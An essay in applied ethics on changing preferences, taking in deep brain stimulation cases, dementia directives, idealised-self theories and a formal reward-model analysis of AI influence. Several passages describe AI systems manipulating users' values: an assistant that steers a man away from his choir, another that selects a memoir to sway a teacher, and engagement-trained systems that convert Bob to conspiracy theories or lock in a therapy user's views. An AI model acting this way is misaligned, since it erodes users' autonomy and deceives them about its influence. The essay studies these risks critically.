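Imagine a man who has moved to a new city and asks an assistant how to spend his evenings. He would most like to join a choir, then a walking club, and would least like to watch television at home. Whenever he mentions the choir, the assistant warns him, accurately, about the audition, the fee and the late bus, and then suggests a series he might enjoy. He usually takes the suggestion and rates the advice highly. A year later, the choir is full and his colleagues have stopped inviting him out. He now sincerely prefers his evenings at home, says he was never really a choir person, and is grateful to the assistant.

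If his own appraisal is the test, the preference passes, but so would the result of any self-ratifying recommendation.

Judging the preference by its origin is more revealing, although the case doesn't quite fit Elster's categories. He treats deliberate steering by other people as manipulation, which he distinguishes from adaptation and condemns outright, but perhaps nobody intended to change the man. Elster discusses a similar question about rulers, who benefit when their subjects are content with little. He denies that this benefit explains the contentment. He thinks subjects adapt because frustration is painful, and that their rulers benefit only by luck.

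With an AI system, the benefit could be part of the explanation. If developers train an assistant on users' satisfaction over many months, training will reinforce any answers that raise it, including those that do so by lowering users' hopes. The assistant would then keep giving such answers because of their effect on users, even if no one had planned it. The risk is smaller if developers train only on ratings of single answers, because training then doesn't reward an answer for making the user easier to please later.

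An assessor applying this test would need the conversation logs, which show what options the assistant raised and how it described them. She would also want to know whether the man ever decided to want less. Elster remarks that direct evidence of how a want formed is usually unavailable, so having the logs is an unusual advantage. Elster's return test would require giving the man a place in the choir, some invitations and a few months without the assistant's steering. If his wish to sing came back, his preference for staying in probably depended on his narrowed options. His ranking has also reversed, with television moving from last to first. Someone who had joined the choir and hated it might show the same reversal, but this man never went, so he can't have learned that he dislikes it. He may still have learned that he enjoys quiet evenings more than he expected.

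To apply Nussbaum's test, the assessor would look at what he has lost. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes affiliation, which is roughly the ability to share one's life with other people. The assessor would check whether he could still find company if he wanted it, for which he would need friends to call, or the money and confidence to join a club. She wouldn't need the logs for this. If he could find company, his evenings would pass the test, however he came to prefer them. They would also pass if the assistant had steered him from the choir to a chess club that suited him less.

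Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a standard that could also cover the chess club. They propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate, instead of matching each user's preferences. One norm for assistants might be that they should not wear down a harmless ambition a user brings to them. The assistant in this example would violate that norm whether or not the man ended up lonely, and whatever he said afterwards.

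Khader's test is to consider what he would prefer if he had company within reach, an even-handed assistant and someone to talk the matter over with. The developer can't arrange these conditions for every user, but it could give a random half of new users a version that presents all their options evenly. If, a year later, many more people in that half were going out and wanted to keep doing so, the developer would know that the steering had changed what people wanted. It would not know which half was better off, because most people in both might endorse the evenings they had. To judge that, it would still need a view of what a flourishing life includes.

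This experiment takes a year, and by then some users will no longer be able to live the way they first wanted. But the developer can read the logs after the first week, while the man still wants to sing and the choir still has a place for him.

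## A patient whose wishes changed when a brain stimulator was switched on

Elster's return test, which puts people back in their old situation to see what they want there, is usually impractical. But doctors treating a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease could do something similar by changing the settings of his brain stimulator.

Parkinson's disease makes movement slow, stiff and shaky. Surgeons can treat these symptoms with deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain carry current from a device implanted in the chest. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who entered hospital in a manic state three years after this operation. The stimulation was causing the mania, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, had run up serious debts and was no longer competent to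 make decisions.

When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. According to Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, the range between too little and too much stimulation had narrowed as the disease progressed, until no setting gave him both a clear mind and reasonable movement. He could live in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and carry out daily tasks.

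The doctors considered him competent only when the stimulation was off, so they asked him to choose then. He chose to have the stimulation and live on the psychiatric ward, where he was then legally committed. Horstkötter and de Wert (2020), in *Ethical Considerations*, add that the doctors arranged to turn the stimulation off periodically so that he could review his decision.

The English summary of the case and Horstkötter and de Wert's account record what he chose without stimulation, but not what he wanted while manic. He may have preferred stimulation in both states, in which case there was no conflict. There is a conflict with other patients, since *Ethical issues in deep brain stimulation* (Schermer, 2011) cites reports of manic patients who refused to let doctors adjust their stimulators because they did not realise that anything was wrong.

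### What competence can settle

The Dutch case is unusually informative because the change was largely reversible. Most effects of stimulation wear off within hours of switching it off, so the patient could return to something like his old outlook for an afternoon and check whether he still approved. The teacher could not do this after a year at the consulting firm. The patient had also lived with the stimulator on and off, and probably remembered both, so he knew more about his options than most people facing a transformative choice.

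His doctors relied on the decision he made with the stimulator off because only a competent patient can consent to treatment. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, explain competence using the law of England and Wales, under which a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Doctors can apply this test without deciding which life is better. The test can also favour the decision a patient makes with the device on. Meier and D'Sa imagine a woman with epilepsy who can weigh a complex decision only when her stimulator is on, because she has seizures without it.

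The Dutch patient decided, while competent, to live in a state in which he would no longer be competent. If his doctors had simply tried to keep him competent, they would have sent him to the nursing home against his considered wishes.

Competence can settle which of a patient's conflicting wishes counts only if she lacks it in one of the two states. Meier and D'Sa show this with a fictional patient, Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. Surgeons offer her a simpler operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer, or a harder one to try to remove it. She is competent at both of her consultations. At the first, with her stimulator on, her mood is low and she finds the risks and recovery of the harder operation unacceptable. At the second, with it off, she feels more confident about managing that operation.

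Meier and D'Sa propose five ways to proceed. The table applies them to Ruth, assuming that her stimulator is normally on.

| Approach | What Ruth would receive | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her decision in the device's usual state | The simpler operation | Her stimulation may change after the operation |
| Follow her latest decision | The harder operation | She may have spent little time in that state |
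| Follow her earliest decision | The simpler operation | She has had the least time to reflect, and the law lets a competent patient change her mind |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state | Unknown | She can only read them with the device on or off |
| Revise the treatment plans until she makes the same choice in both states | A plan she accepts either way | There may be no such plan |

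Whoever controls the device can influence the result under the first three approaches. If the surgeons had seen Ruth first with the stimulator off and then with it on, her latest decision would have been to have the simpler operation. Giving priority to the usual state also means that the longer a doctor leaves the stimulator on, the stronger the claim of the preferences it produces, so the treatment could generate its own endorsement. Horstkötter and de Wert note that patients depend largely on their doctors for the settings, so this is a practical concern.

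The most thorough approach is to show Ruth the reasons she gave in the other state. A doctor would record her explanation word for word in one state, wait for the stimulation to wear off or take effect, and ask her again before showing her the first explanation. To treat both states equally, the doctor would then have to switch the device back and show her the second explanation. This could expose a factual mistake, such as overestimating the risk of dying whenever her mood was low. But Ruth understands her options in both states and disagrees with herself about whether the risk is worth taking. If she still disagrees after reading both explanations, she has no neutral state in which to decide between them.

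### Which self is authentic?

Another way to break the tie would be to ask which state is authentic, meaning which one expresses who the patient really is. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer thinks the Dutch patient faced a conflict between authenticity and autonomy, understood as mental competence. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, finds this somewhat speculative because Kraemer's conclusions depend on one patient's testimony. *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), a reply to Kraemer, treats authenticity as part of autonomy and concludes that competence alone is not a reliable sign that someone can decide autonomously.

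On either view, doctors would need a way to recognise authenticity. Schermer thinks the important question is whether the patient experiences the changes as disrupting his life story. This test respects the patient, but the stimulation has changed the person who answers, so a stimulator that made people comfortable with all its effects would pass.

In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) judge authenticity over time and by a person's values, which they distinguish from her traits. On such an account, a shy woman who became outgoing after surgery might be more herself than before if she had always valued company and her shyness had kept her from it. The account is harder to apply when stimulation changes many of a patient's values at once, because fewer old values remain to support the new ones.

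Studies of how much patients change have had mixed results. In an early interview study that Horstkötter and de Wert cite, 19 of 29 patients said they did not recognise themselves as the same person after surgery. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) were more careful in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, because they started before the operation. They asked patients with Parkinson's disease to name the three characteristics they most feared losing. The patients and their care partners, mostly spouses, then rated how strongly the patient showed each one before surgery and six and twelve months after it.

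Of the 49 patients who completed the study, 23 reported a substantial increase in at least one of these characteristics after six months, and 4 reported a substantial decrease. Their partners reported such increases for 21 patients and such decreases for 4. This method suits the problem of changing values because the patients chose the criteria before the stimulation could affect their judgment, and someone without a stimulator checked the results. But it would miss a change that no one had worried about beforehand. A patient might keep his humour and kindness, for example, and still become reckless with money.

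Patients and relatives don't always agree. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 patients with stimulators and their close relatives to look back and say how the patient's personality had changed. Twelve patients and 13 relatives reported that the patient had become less extraverted. But eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, which includes being helpful and trusting, while seven relatives thought the patient had become less so. (The study's abstract gives the second figure as four, but seven matches the percentage in its results.)

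The relatives could be wrong. They had to remember what the patient was like several years earlier, and a spouse may find someone less agreeable because he no longer needs so much help. Neither study had an untreated comparison group, so the disease itself may explain some of the changes.

### The contented patient with dementia

Doctors cannot switch off dementia to ask a patient what she thinks of her new life. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this problem famous with the case of Margo, a real patient to whose story he added an imaginary advance directive, a document that tells doctors how to treat a person who has lost competence. As *Dementia, identity and the role of friends* (Cowley, 2018) describes the example, Margo can't recognise her family or remember her life, but she seems full of childish delight. In the directive, which she signed before her dementia, she refused life-saving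 treatment. She now has pneumonia, which is easy to treat but will kill her if untreated. Dworkin thinks doctors should follow the directive and let her die.

Dworkin's argument in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) depends on the view that we respect people's choices because doing so allows them to shape their lives according to their own values and convictions. He rejects the alternative explanation, that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people do things they know are bad for them, such as smoking. On this view, someone with serious dementia has lost the ability to shape her life, but her earlier self had it, and how her life ends is part of the life she was shaping.

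Dworkin tests this with three versions of a case. A Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions, has signed a document refusing them even if he later begs for one.

- In the first version, he needs a transfusion to live and pleads for it while competent. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, because he has changed his mind.
- In the second, an accident has temporarily deranged him, and he asks for the transfusion in that state. He will be appalled when he recovers. Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy.
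- In the third, he pleads for it while competent, but everyone is confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. Dworkin would still give it to him.

He will regret the transfusion in both the second and the third versions, so regret cannot explain why Dworkin treats them differently. The difference depends on whether he was competent when he changed his mind. Dworkin applies the same principle to dementia and accepts its harsh consequence. If a patient signed a directive while competent and now pleads to live, respect for her autonomy requires doctors to withhold treatment. He allows that they might find themselves unable to do so, or might have other good reasons to treat her, but treating her would still violate her autonomy.

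The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees, arguing in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. She would have them assess the patient's present interests. Margo enjoys her days and has nothing to gain from protecting an idea of dignity she no longer understands.

Dresser (2018) adds in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* that people often overestimate how much illness or disability will harm their well-being. Patients with dementia often adapt to a life very different from the one they used to value, and many forget the concerns that led them to sign a directive.

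How much this evidence counts against a directive depends on why the person signed it. If Margo refused treatment because she expected dementia to be miserable, her happiness shows she was wrong, and it is hard to see why doctors should act on her mistake. But she may have expected to be happy and still not wanted her life to end that way. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* explains Dworkin's distinction between experiential interests, which concern how pleasant life feels, and critical interests, which concern what makes it meaningful. A better forecast of Margo's mood would correct a mistake about her experiential interests, but might not change her view of her critical interests.

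In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska questions whether the two selves differ as sharply as Dworkin supposes. She disputes his claims that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. If a patient can no longer manage her affairs but still cares about something for its own sake, such as being kind to the other residents, her present values deserve some of the respect that Dworkin reserves for her earlier ones. Margo may have lost the ability to care in this way, but many people with milder dementia still have it.

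Dworkin and the Dutch doctors both gave authority to the competent self, but the Dutch patient was much better informed than Margo. He had experienced life with the stimulator on and with it off, and the doctors could keep asking him whether he still agreed. Margo signed her directive before she had experienced dementia, and she can never review it knowing what dementia is like. Competence gives her earlier self a claim to decide, but that claim would be stronger if she had experienced the life she was refusing.

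### Agreeing in advance who decides

The teacher can't switch her new values off, but she could copy parts of the Dutch arrangement. She might take a year's leave instead of resigning. Before she goes, she could write down her reasons for and against consulting, then do the same after several months at the firm. She could then teach for a term and read both accounts before deciding. This wouldn't make her exactly who she was before. Even a patient who turns off a stimulator keeps his memories of life with it, along with some scarring in the brain. But she would have considered the choice both as a teacher and as a consultant, and could still return to either career.

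She should also agree beforehand how to settle a disagreement between the two accounts. Otherwise an adviser, human or AI, could get the answer it preferred by choosing when to ask her. She might agree to leave teaching for good only if she wants to both at the end of her year away and after her term back at school. This rule favours her old life, because teaching again may revive her love of it. That is reasonable if the school would not take her back a second time, but harder to justify if she could return to teaching whenever she liked.

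A person can't try out dementia before writing a directive, but she can still prepare better than Margo did. Dresser recommends learning what the condition is like from people who live with it. She could also state whether her refusal of treatment should apply even if she seems happy and asks to be treated. Her doctors would then know she had considered that she might be content, although Dresser would still object to letting a happy patient die because of the directive.

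## The adviser who has tried every life: endorsement by an idealised self

The last of the four candidate judges is an idealised self, a version of the person who would somehow have tried every life open to them, much as the Dutch patient had tried both of the lives he was choosing between. If the teacher's earlier and later selves disagree, she could ask what her idealised self would recommend, apparently without having to side with either of them.

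### Full information

The simplest argument for consulting such an adviser is that people want things by mistake. In an article on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 describe someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. The desires he would have if he knew the facts seem a better guide to his good than his actual desire. But a fully informed person has different needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, while his fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look. Several philosophers therefore ask what the informed self would advise the actual one to do.

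Peter Railton's 1986 version is the best known. In his view, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they considered their actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Such theories are called full-information accounts. The information has to be vivid because the adviser must know what it is like to live a life, and Paul thinks a prospective parent lacks this knowledge.

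The philosopher David Enoch objects that these accounts have no good reason to idealise. People repair a watch because there is a correct time independent of what it shows. But if the teacher's good depends only on what she wants, there is no independent answer for better-informed wants to match, and so no reason to prefer them to the wants she has. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that there are independent facts about what each life would be like, even if there are none about which is better. A woman who longs to marry her school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines and not the one she would get. He compares the adviser to a careful ice cream test in which people cleanse their palates between flavours and the tester varies the order. We can see that this test is better than a careless one without knowing which flavour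 will win.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, developed a similar idea to answer the practical question of what a superintelligent AI should be built to do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him, and Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B.

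Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, and then act where those wishes agreed. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that Railton was defining a person's good, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a way for an AI to find out about it. His method can therefore tolerate some errors that would refute a definition.

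Yudkowsky used three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, but might find the wishes of a much wiser Fred incomprehensible.
- Spread is how far the result is unpredictable, for example because the person could develop in several directions.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who would not want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't, which is a self-frustrating choice on a small scale.

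He thought distance and spread should weaken a recommendation to do something much faster than a warning against it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should leave their options open. (Before he finished the paper, Yudkowsky had demoted some of his rules about influence from the AI's starting design to features that people might choose later.)

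The teacher's choice has a lot of spread, because she could become a contented consultant or a contented teacher. A very powerful AI should therefore not push her into either life. This is sensible, but she has asked for advice, and she already knew her options were open. Yudkowsky also warned that human helpers should rarely extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, since people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. An assistant discussing a job offer is arguably closer to a human helper than to a superintelligence. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a wiki about AI alignment, restricts the proposal to extremely advanced systems that their builders are very confident they can align.

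### Remembering and forgetting

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that such accounts are unworkable, fifteen years before he defended their use of idealisation. He starts from the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another as she otherwise would have. As Villiger notes, Sobel was writing twenty years before Paul's book and already described "revelatory experiences" that show people the importance of facts they knew but had been indifferent to.

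Suppose the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. Sobel's example, which he repeats in the 2009 paper, is a first kiss. After trying several of her possible first kisses, the adviser can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anybody. If the teacher's adviser spends twenty years in consulting and then takes the post in the small town, she learns what it is like to come back to teaching, but not what it is like never to have left.

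Suppose instead that she forgets each life before starting the next. She experiences every life fresh, but never has two in mind to compare. Sobel therefore considers restoring all her memories at the end. But he objects that suddenly remembering a life, from an outlook shaped by many others, may be very different from having lived it. The adviser might have been content for twenty years at the school, yet feel impatient when she recalls them because she also remembers running a company.

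His two stranger worries were that the process might drive the adviser mad, and that she might have enjoyed such an exalted existence that she judged her ordinary self better off dead. Someone might view life after severe brain damage in much the same way, by comparing it with life before. A defender could specify that the adviser stays sane, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 observe that perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for her would go mad, in which case no suitable adviser exists.

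They suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of the teacher that had developed along different paths, and some of them would vote and bargain over what she should do. No version would need to live every life or have her memory erased. But no member could compare her own life with all the others, and the designers would have to choose the members. If most of the possible lives ended in madness, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad.

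These difficulties are serious for someone who wants a complete ranking of lives, but an adviser can often manage without one. The teacher does not need to live through a wrongful imprisonment to know that she would rather teach. But the comparison is hardest in choices like hers, where each life teaches people to appreciate it.

### An adviser who has become someone else

Even an adviser who could compare all the lives might be the wrong person to ask. Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that her adviser may care about different things. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. But if the person herself lacks empathy, she may be unmoved by what an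 empathetic version of her would want, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves it would.

Rosati also doubted that the adviser could exist. Eating liquorice rather than peach ice cream does not change a person's tastes, but fully appreciating a life of close attention to other people, or one of cultivated indifference, requires being a certain sort of person. To appreciate both lives, the adviser would have to change personality so completely between them that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

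Norlin thinks this shows that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the objection applies only if full information means everything there is to know. If it means everything the actual person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. This narrower definition would deal with Fred's boxes and the glass of bleach, but it gives up much of what made the adviser useful in a transformative choice because, if Paul is right, the teacher cannot know what it is like to be a consultant who loves winning before she becomes one.

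Rosati also complained that these accounts identify people with their current motivations, although someone's ideal of the person she should be may conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that such an ideal is itself one of the person's motivations. If so, the teacher's adviser would start out wanting to remain someone who cares about her pupils, but she might no longer want this after trying every life.

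### The same experiences in a different order

Suppose the teacher's adviser needs to try only two things, a year at the firm and a year at the school. She starts with the teacher's present values, and each year moves her values halfway towards those of the life she is living. The values of life at the firm are 9 for the job and 2 for staying, and those of life at the school are 3 for the job and 8 for staying. The table shows how she values the two options at each stage.

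| Order | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, then school | Job 5, stay 6 | Job 7, stay 4 | Job 5, stay 6 |
| School, then firm | Job 5, stay 6 | Job 4, stay 7 | Job 6.5, stay 4.5 |

Both versions of the adviser have had the same two experiences, and neither has missed a fact or made a reasoning error. The one who finishes at the school recommends staying by one point, and the one who finishes at the firm recommends the job by two. More experience doesn't resolve the disagreement. If the first version repeats both years, her values return to 7 and 4 after the year at the firm and to 5 and 6 after the year at the school, and they will keep changing for as long as she alternates between the two.

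If the designers let the two versions vote, the result is a tie. Averaging their scores gives the job 5.75 and staying 5.25, so the job wins, but giving the first version more than two thirds of the weight would reverse the result. The designers therefore face the same weighting problem as Pettigrew's rule, which the advisers were supposed to make unnecessary. They also can't treat the effect of the last year as a distortion to remove, because coming to love a life may be part of understanding it.

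The result depends on how strongly each year changes her. If each year moved her only a tenth of the way, she would recommend staying in either order, by 5.84 to 5.16 or by 5.78 to 5.22. Whether the path of reflection affects its outcome in a given case is therefore partly an empirical question.

### Many end points

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this kind of dependence could be common. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is stored in one part of its program. Engineers could give the robot more knowledge and check that its goal stayed the same. People have no such component, only a tangle of desires, habits and principles that idealisation is meant to turn into a consistent set of values. Nobody can require idealisation to preserve a person's true values, because on this theory her true values are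 whatever it produces.

He asks us to imagine an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If her idealised self must have full information, that self has presumably read it and is now an egoist who is glad to have been enlightened. The altruist can predict all this and still not know whether the book would enlighten or corrupt her.

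Someone therefore has to choose the procedure. Giving the idealised self all the facts isn't enough, because the facts don't establish how she should balance a strong intuition against an elegant principle, or why she should trust her judgement more when she is calm than when she is angry. If she decided for herself which procedure is best, almost any procedure would pass. As Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap." If I brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, I could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as an awakening, just as Dracula's bite makes the vampires praise the bite.

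Defenders could break the circle by letting the present person choose the idealising procedure. The teacher might trust a version of herself who has spent time in both lives and talked them over with her family, but not one who has spent years among people who mock small towns. Carlsmith objects that she may be as torn about the procedure as she is about the job, and that she could choose badly, for example by refusing to hear more evidence. He also asks why her opinions about procedures should overrule the other things she cares about. If she learned that her chosen procedure would make her indifferent to her pupils, she could reasonably distrust it.

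An adviser could allow for this by telling her where a procedure seems to lead and letting her change it. In a comment on the essay, one reader suggests going further and idealising in "baby steps", so that a slightly improved self approves the next improvement. Carlsmith accepts this as a reasonable rule of thumb. It helps most at the beginning, when the improvements are obvious, such as deciding after a night's sleep, and the commenter concedes that it quickly becomes less useful after that. Small steps can also add up to a large change that the person would have refused at the start, as happened to the man who gave up on his choir one evening at a time.

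Another defence is that the end points may largely agree. Carlsmith grants that few, if any, of his plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can safely conclude that doing so would be a mistake. Arbital applies this to a whole population. If almost everyone's extrapolated wishes agree that an AI should not turn people into paperclips but differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and leave the second alone. The teacher might use agreement to rule out a third offer from a firm that is about to collapse, but she can't use it to choose between the school and the consulting job if her idealised selves disagree about them.

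Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are possible advisers, none of whom has authority over a person unless she gives it to them. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it. But then the proposal doesn't avoid choosing between the earlier and the later self, because the earlier self still decides, with better advice than she had before.

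### Judging the route

Perhaps how a person's values change matters more than where they end up. Even coherent extrapolated volition depends on a view about which kinds of change are progress. Arbital counts a change as progress if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better, but notes that terms such as "know more" already seem value-laden.

The philosopher Agnes Callard examines one such route in *Aspiration* (2018). Her aspirant is trying to acquire a value that she only partly grasps. A student might take a class in classical music because she suspects there is more in the music than she can hear. She can't yet give the full reason for listening, since only someone who already loved the music could. She may rely on smaller reasons, such as a good grade, but she would be disappointed to get the grade and hear nothing new. Callard calls such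 reasons proleptic. They combine something the student already appreciates with an acknowledgement that it falls short of the value she is trying to learn. The student changes through long effort, treating her present taste as inadequate and looking to a later self for the standard.

This distinguishes two people whom the three-self table would treat alike. The teacher in our example doesn't think she is missing anything by not caring about winning, so if consulting gave her that desire, it would be something that happened to her. Another teacher with the same numbers might consider herself timid and want to learn to enjoy a contest. For her, taking the job could be an aspiration, and her later approval would mean she had succeeded at something she had been trying to do.

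But a man who joins a sect may also regard his understanding as inadequate, work hard to improve it and trust that he will see the point later. His view of his own situation is much like the music student's. If we say that she is learning and he is not, we assume that the music has something to appreciate and that the sect's teaching has nothing comparable. That may well be true, but we were examining how each person came to change so that we wouldn't have to make that judgement.

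Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change in her essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023). She argues that AI systems could do harm by causing illegitimate changes in people's values or by preventing legitimate ones (lock-in). Her tentative criterion for legitimacy is roughly how far the process leaves a person able to direct how her own values develop. To apply it, we might ask whether the person could notice what was happening, question it and change course.

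We can apply this test to the sect without deciding whether its teaching is true. If the leaders cut the man off from his friends and punish doubt, they have damaged his ability to change course, whereas the music student can argue with her teacher or drop the class. The test works less well for the child whose parents made her continue the piano. She could not stop, yet many people would call her lessons education. We could say that the lessons gave her more control over her life later, or that children are a special case, but we need a view of what a good upbringing is to defend either answer.

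The egoist novel causes the opposite problem. The altruist can close the book, discuss it and read a rebuttal, so the process seems legitimate even if its effect on her is predictable. Carlsmith considers another possible sign of manipulation, that a method would have worked whatever its message. This counts against a pattern of pixels that could convince people of anything. But it also counts against ordinary attachments, since the teacher would presumably have come to love a different town if she had grown up there. And it doesn't count against a novel that works because of its content.

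Both accounts therefore make assumptions, but Ammann's assumes less. To apply it, we have to believe that people should be able to question and reverse changes in their values, but we don't have to know whether competition is better than a quiet life. Someone who thinks obedience is a virtue could reject even that belief.

An AI assistant could also exploit a gap in the test. It might search a thousand accurate memoirs by consultants for the one most likely to make this particular teacher want the job. She could read it freely, find no errors and argue with every page, just as she could if a friend had lent her the same book. To tell the two cases apart, an assessor would need to know why the assistant chose that memoir and whether it would have searched as hard for one about a teacher who stayed.

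## An AI assistant that can change its user: eight definitions of alignment compared

An assistant that searches for the memoir most likely to make the teacher want the job may be doing what its developers trained it to do. Whether training rewards it for changing her depends on whether the developers score the result by her values as a teacher when she asked, her values as a consultant a year later, or someone else's values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this choice formally and compares eight ways of making it.

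### Adding a state of mind to the standard model

AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the situations that can arise (states), the actions a system can take, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a set number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function never changes, so the model cannot represent a user who comes to want something else.

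Carroll and colleagues add the user's state of mind, written θ. It covers anything in her that affects how she scores an action, such as her values, beliefs or mood. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the score that a person in that state of mind would give to action a when it leads from state s to state s′. The transition rule now covers the next state and the next state of mind together:

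P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An action can therefore change the person who scores it. The three-self table is a small version of this model, with one state of mind in each row.

In the model, developers know all these reward functions and how each action would change the user. No real developer knows this much, but the assumption rules out ignorance as the cause of any difficulty that remains.

A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The teacher's choice is normatively ambiguous because her two possible later selves disagree.

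In the model, a policy influences a person if it makes any way her state of mind could develop more or less likely than it would be if the system did nothing (the no-action baseline). An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that is best under it does so. Influence here includes side effects, so a system can influence someone without being designed to.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

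Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind. His two states of mind score the actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

The case is ambiguous because original Bob thinks the system should never show him the theories, even if he comes to believe them, while influenced Bob thinks it always should, even if he stops believing them.

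The first way to score a policy is real-time reward, which uses the values that the person has at each step:

U = Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

This seems reasonable, because the person at each step is the one living through it. Suppose that Bob starts in his original state of mind. The totals are:

| Horizon | Always show the theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
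| 3 steps | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

Original Bob's objection counts only once, because Bob has changed by the second step. With a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained for long-term engagement have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user's state of mind at that moment.

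A defender of real-time reward could accept the result. If the numbers are right, Bob's later enthusiasm outweighs his first objection. If it doesn't, original Bob should have given a lower score. But the score he needs to prevent his conversion depends on the horizon. Over 100 steps, he would have to score the first showing below −8,900. Influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

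Real-time reward can favor influencing a person even when her original and changed selves would both always prefer that the system do nothing. In another of the paper's examples, the original person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed person scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing totals 15, but influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second total is higher because the changed person gives everything a high score. Pettigrew's weights had to deal with the same problem of easily pleased selves, but real-time reward has no weights to limit it.

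### Scoring by the first values or the last

Initial reward scores every step by the values the person had at the start. Doing nothing for three steps scores 30 by Bob's original values, and seeing the theories at every step scores −300, so the system leaves him alone.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, the same objective scores showing him the theories at 300 and doing nothing at −300. The system therefore keeps showing them, although he would return to his original state of mind if it stopped. If a chance event changed his mind anyway, the best policy under this objective would be to convert him again. This is the lock-in that Ammann warned about. Relearning his values every few months might not help, because each time he would sincerely ask for more.

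Carroll and colleagues describe how a therapy chatbot could cause lock-in. Its developers learn what a user, Charlie, initially wants, then train the chatbot to satisfy those initial wants over many conversations. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

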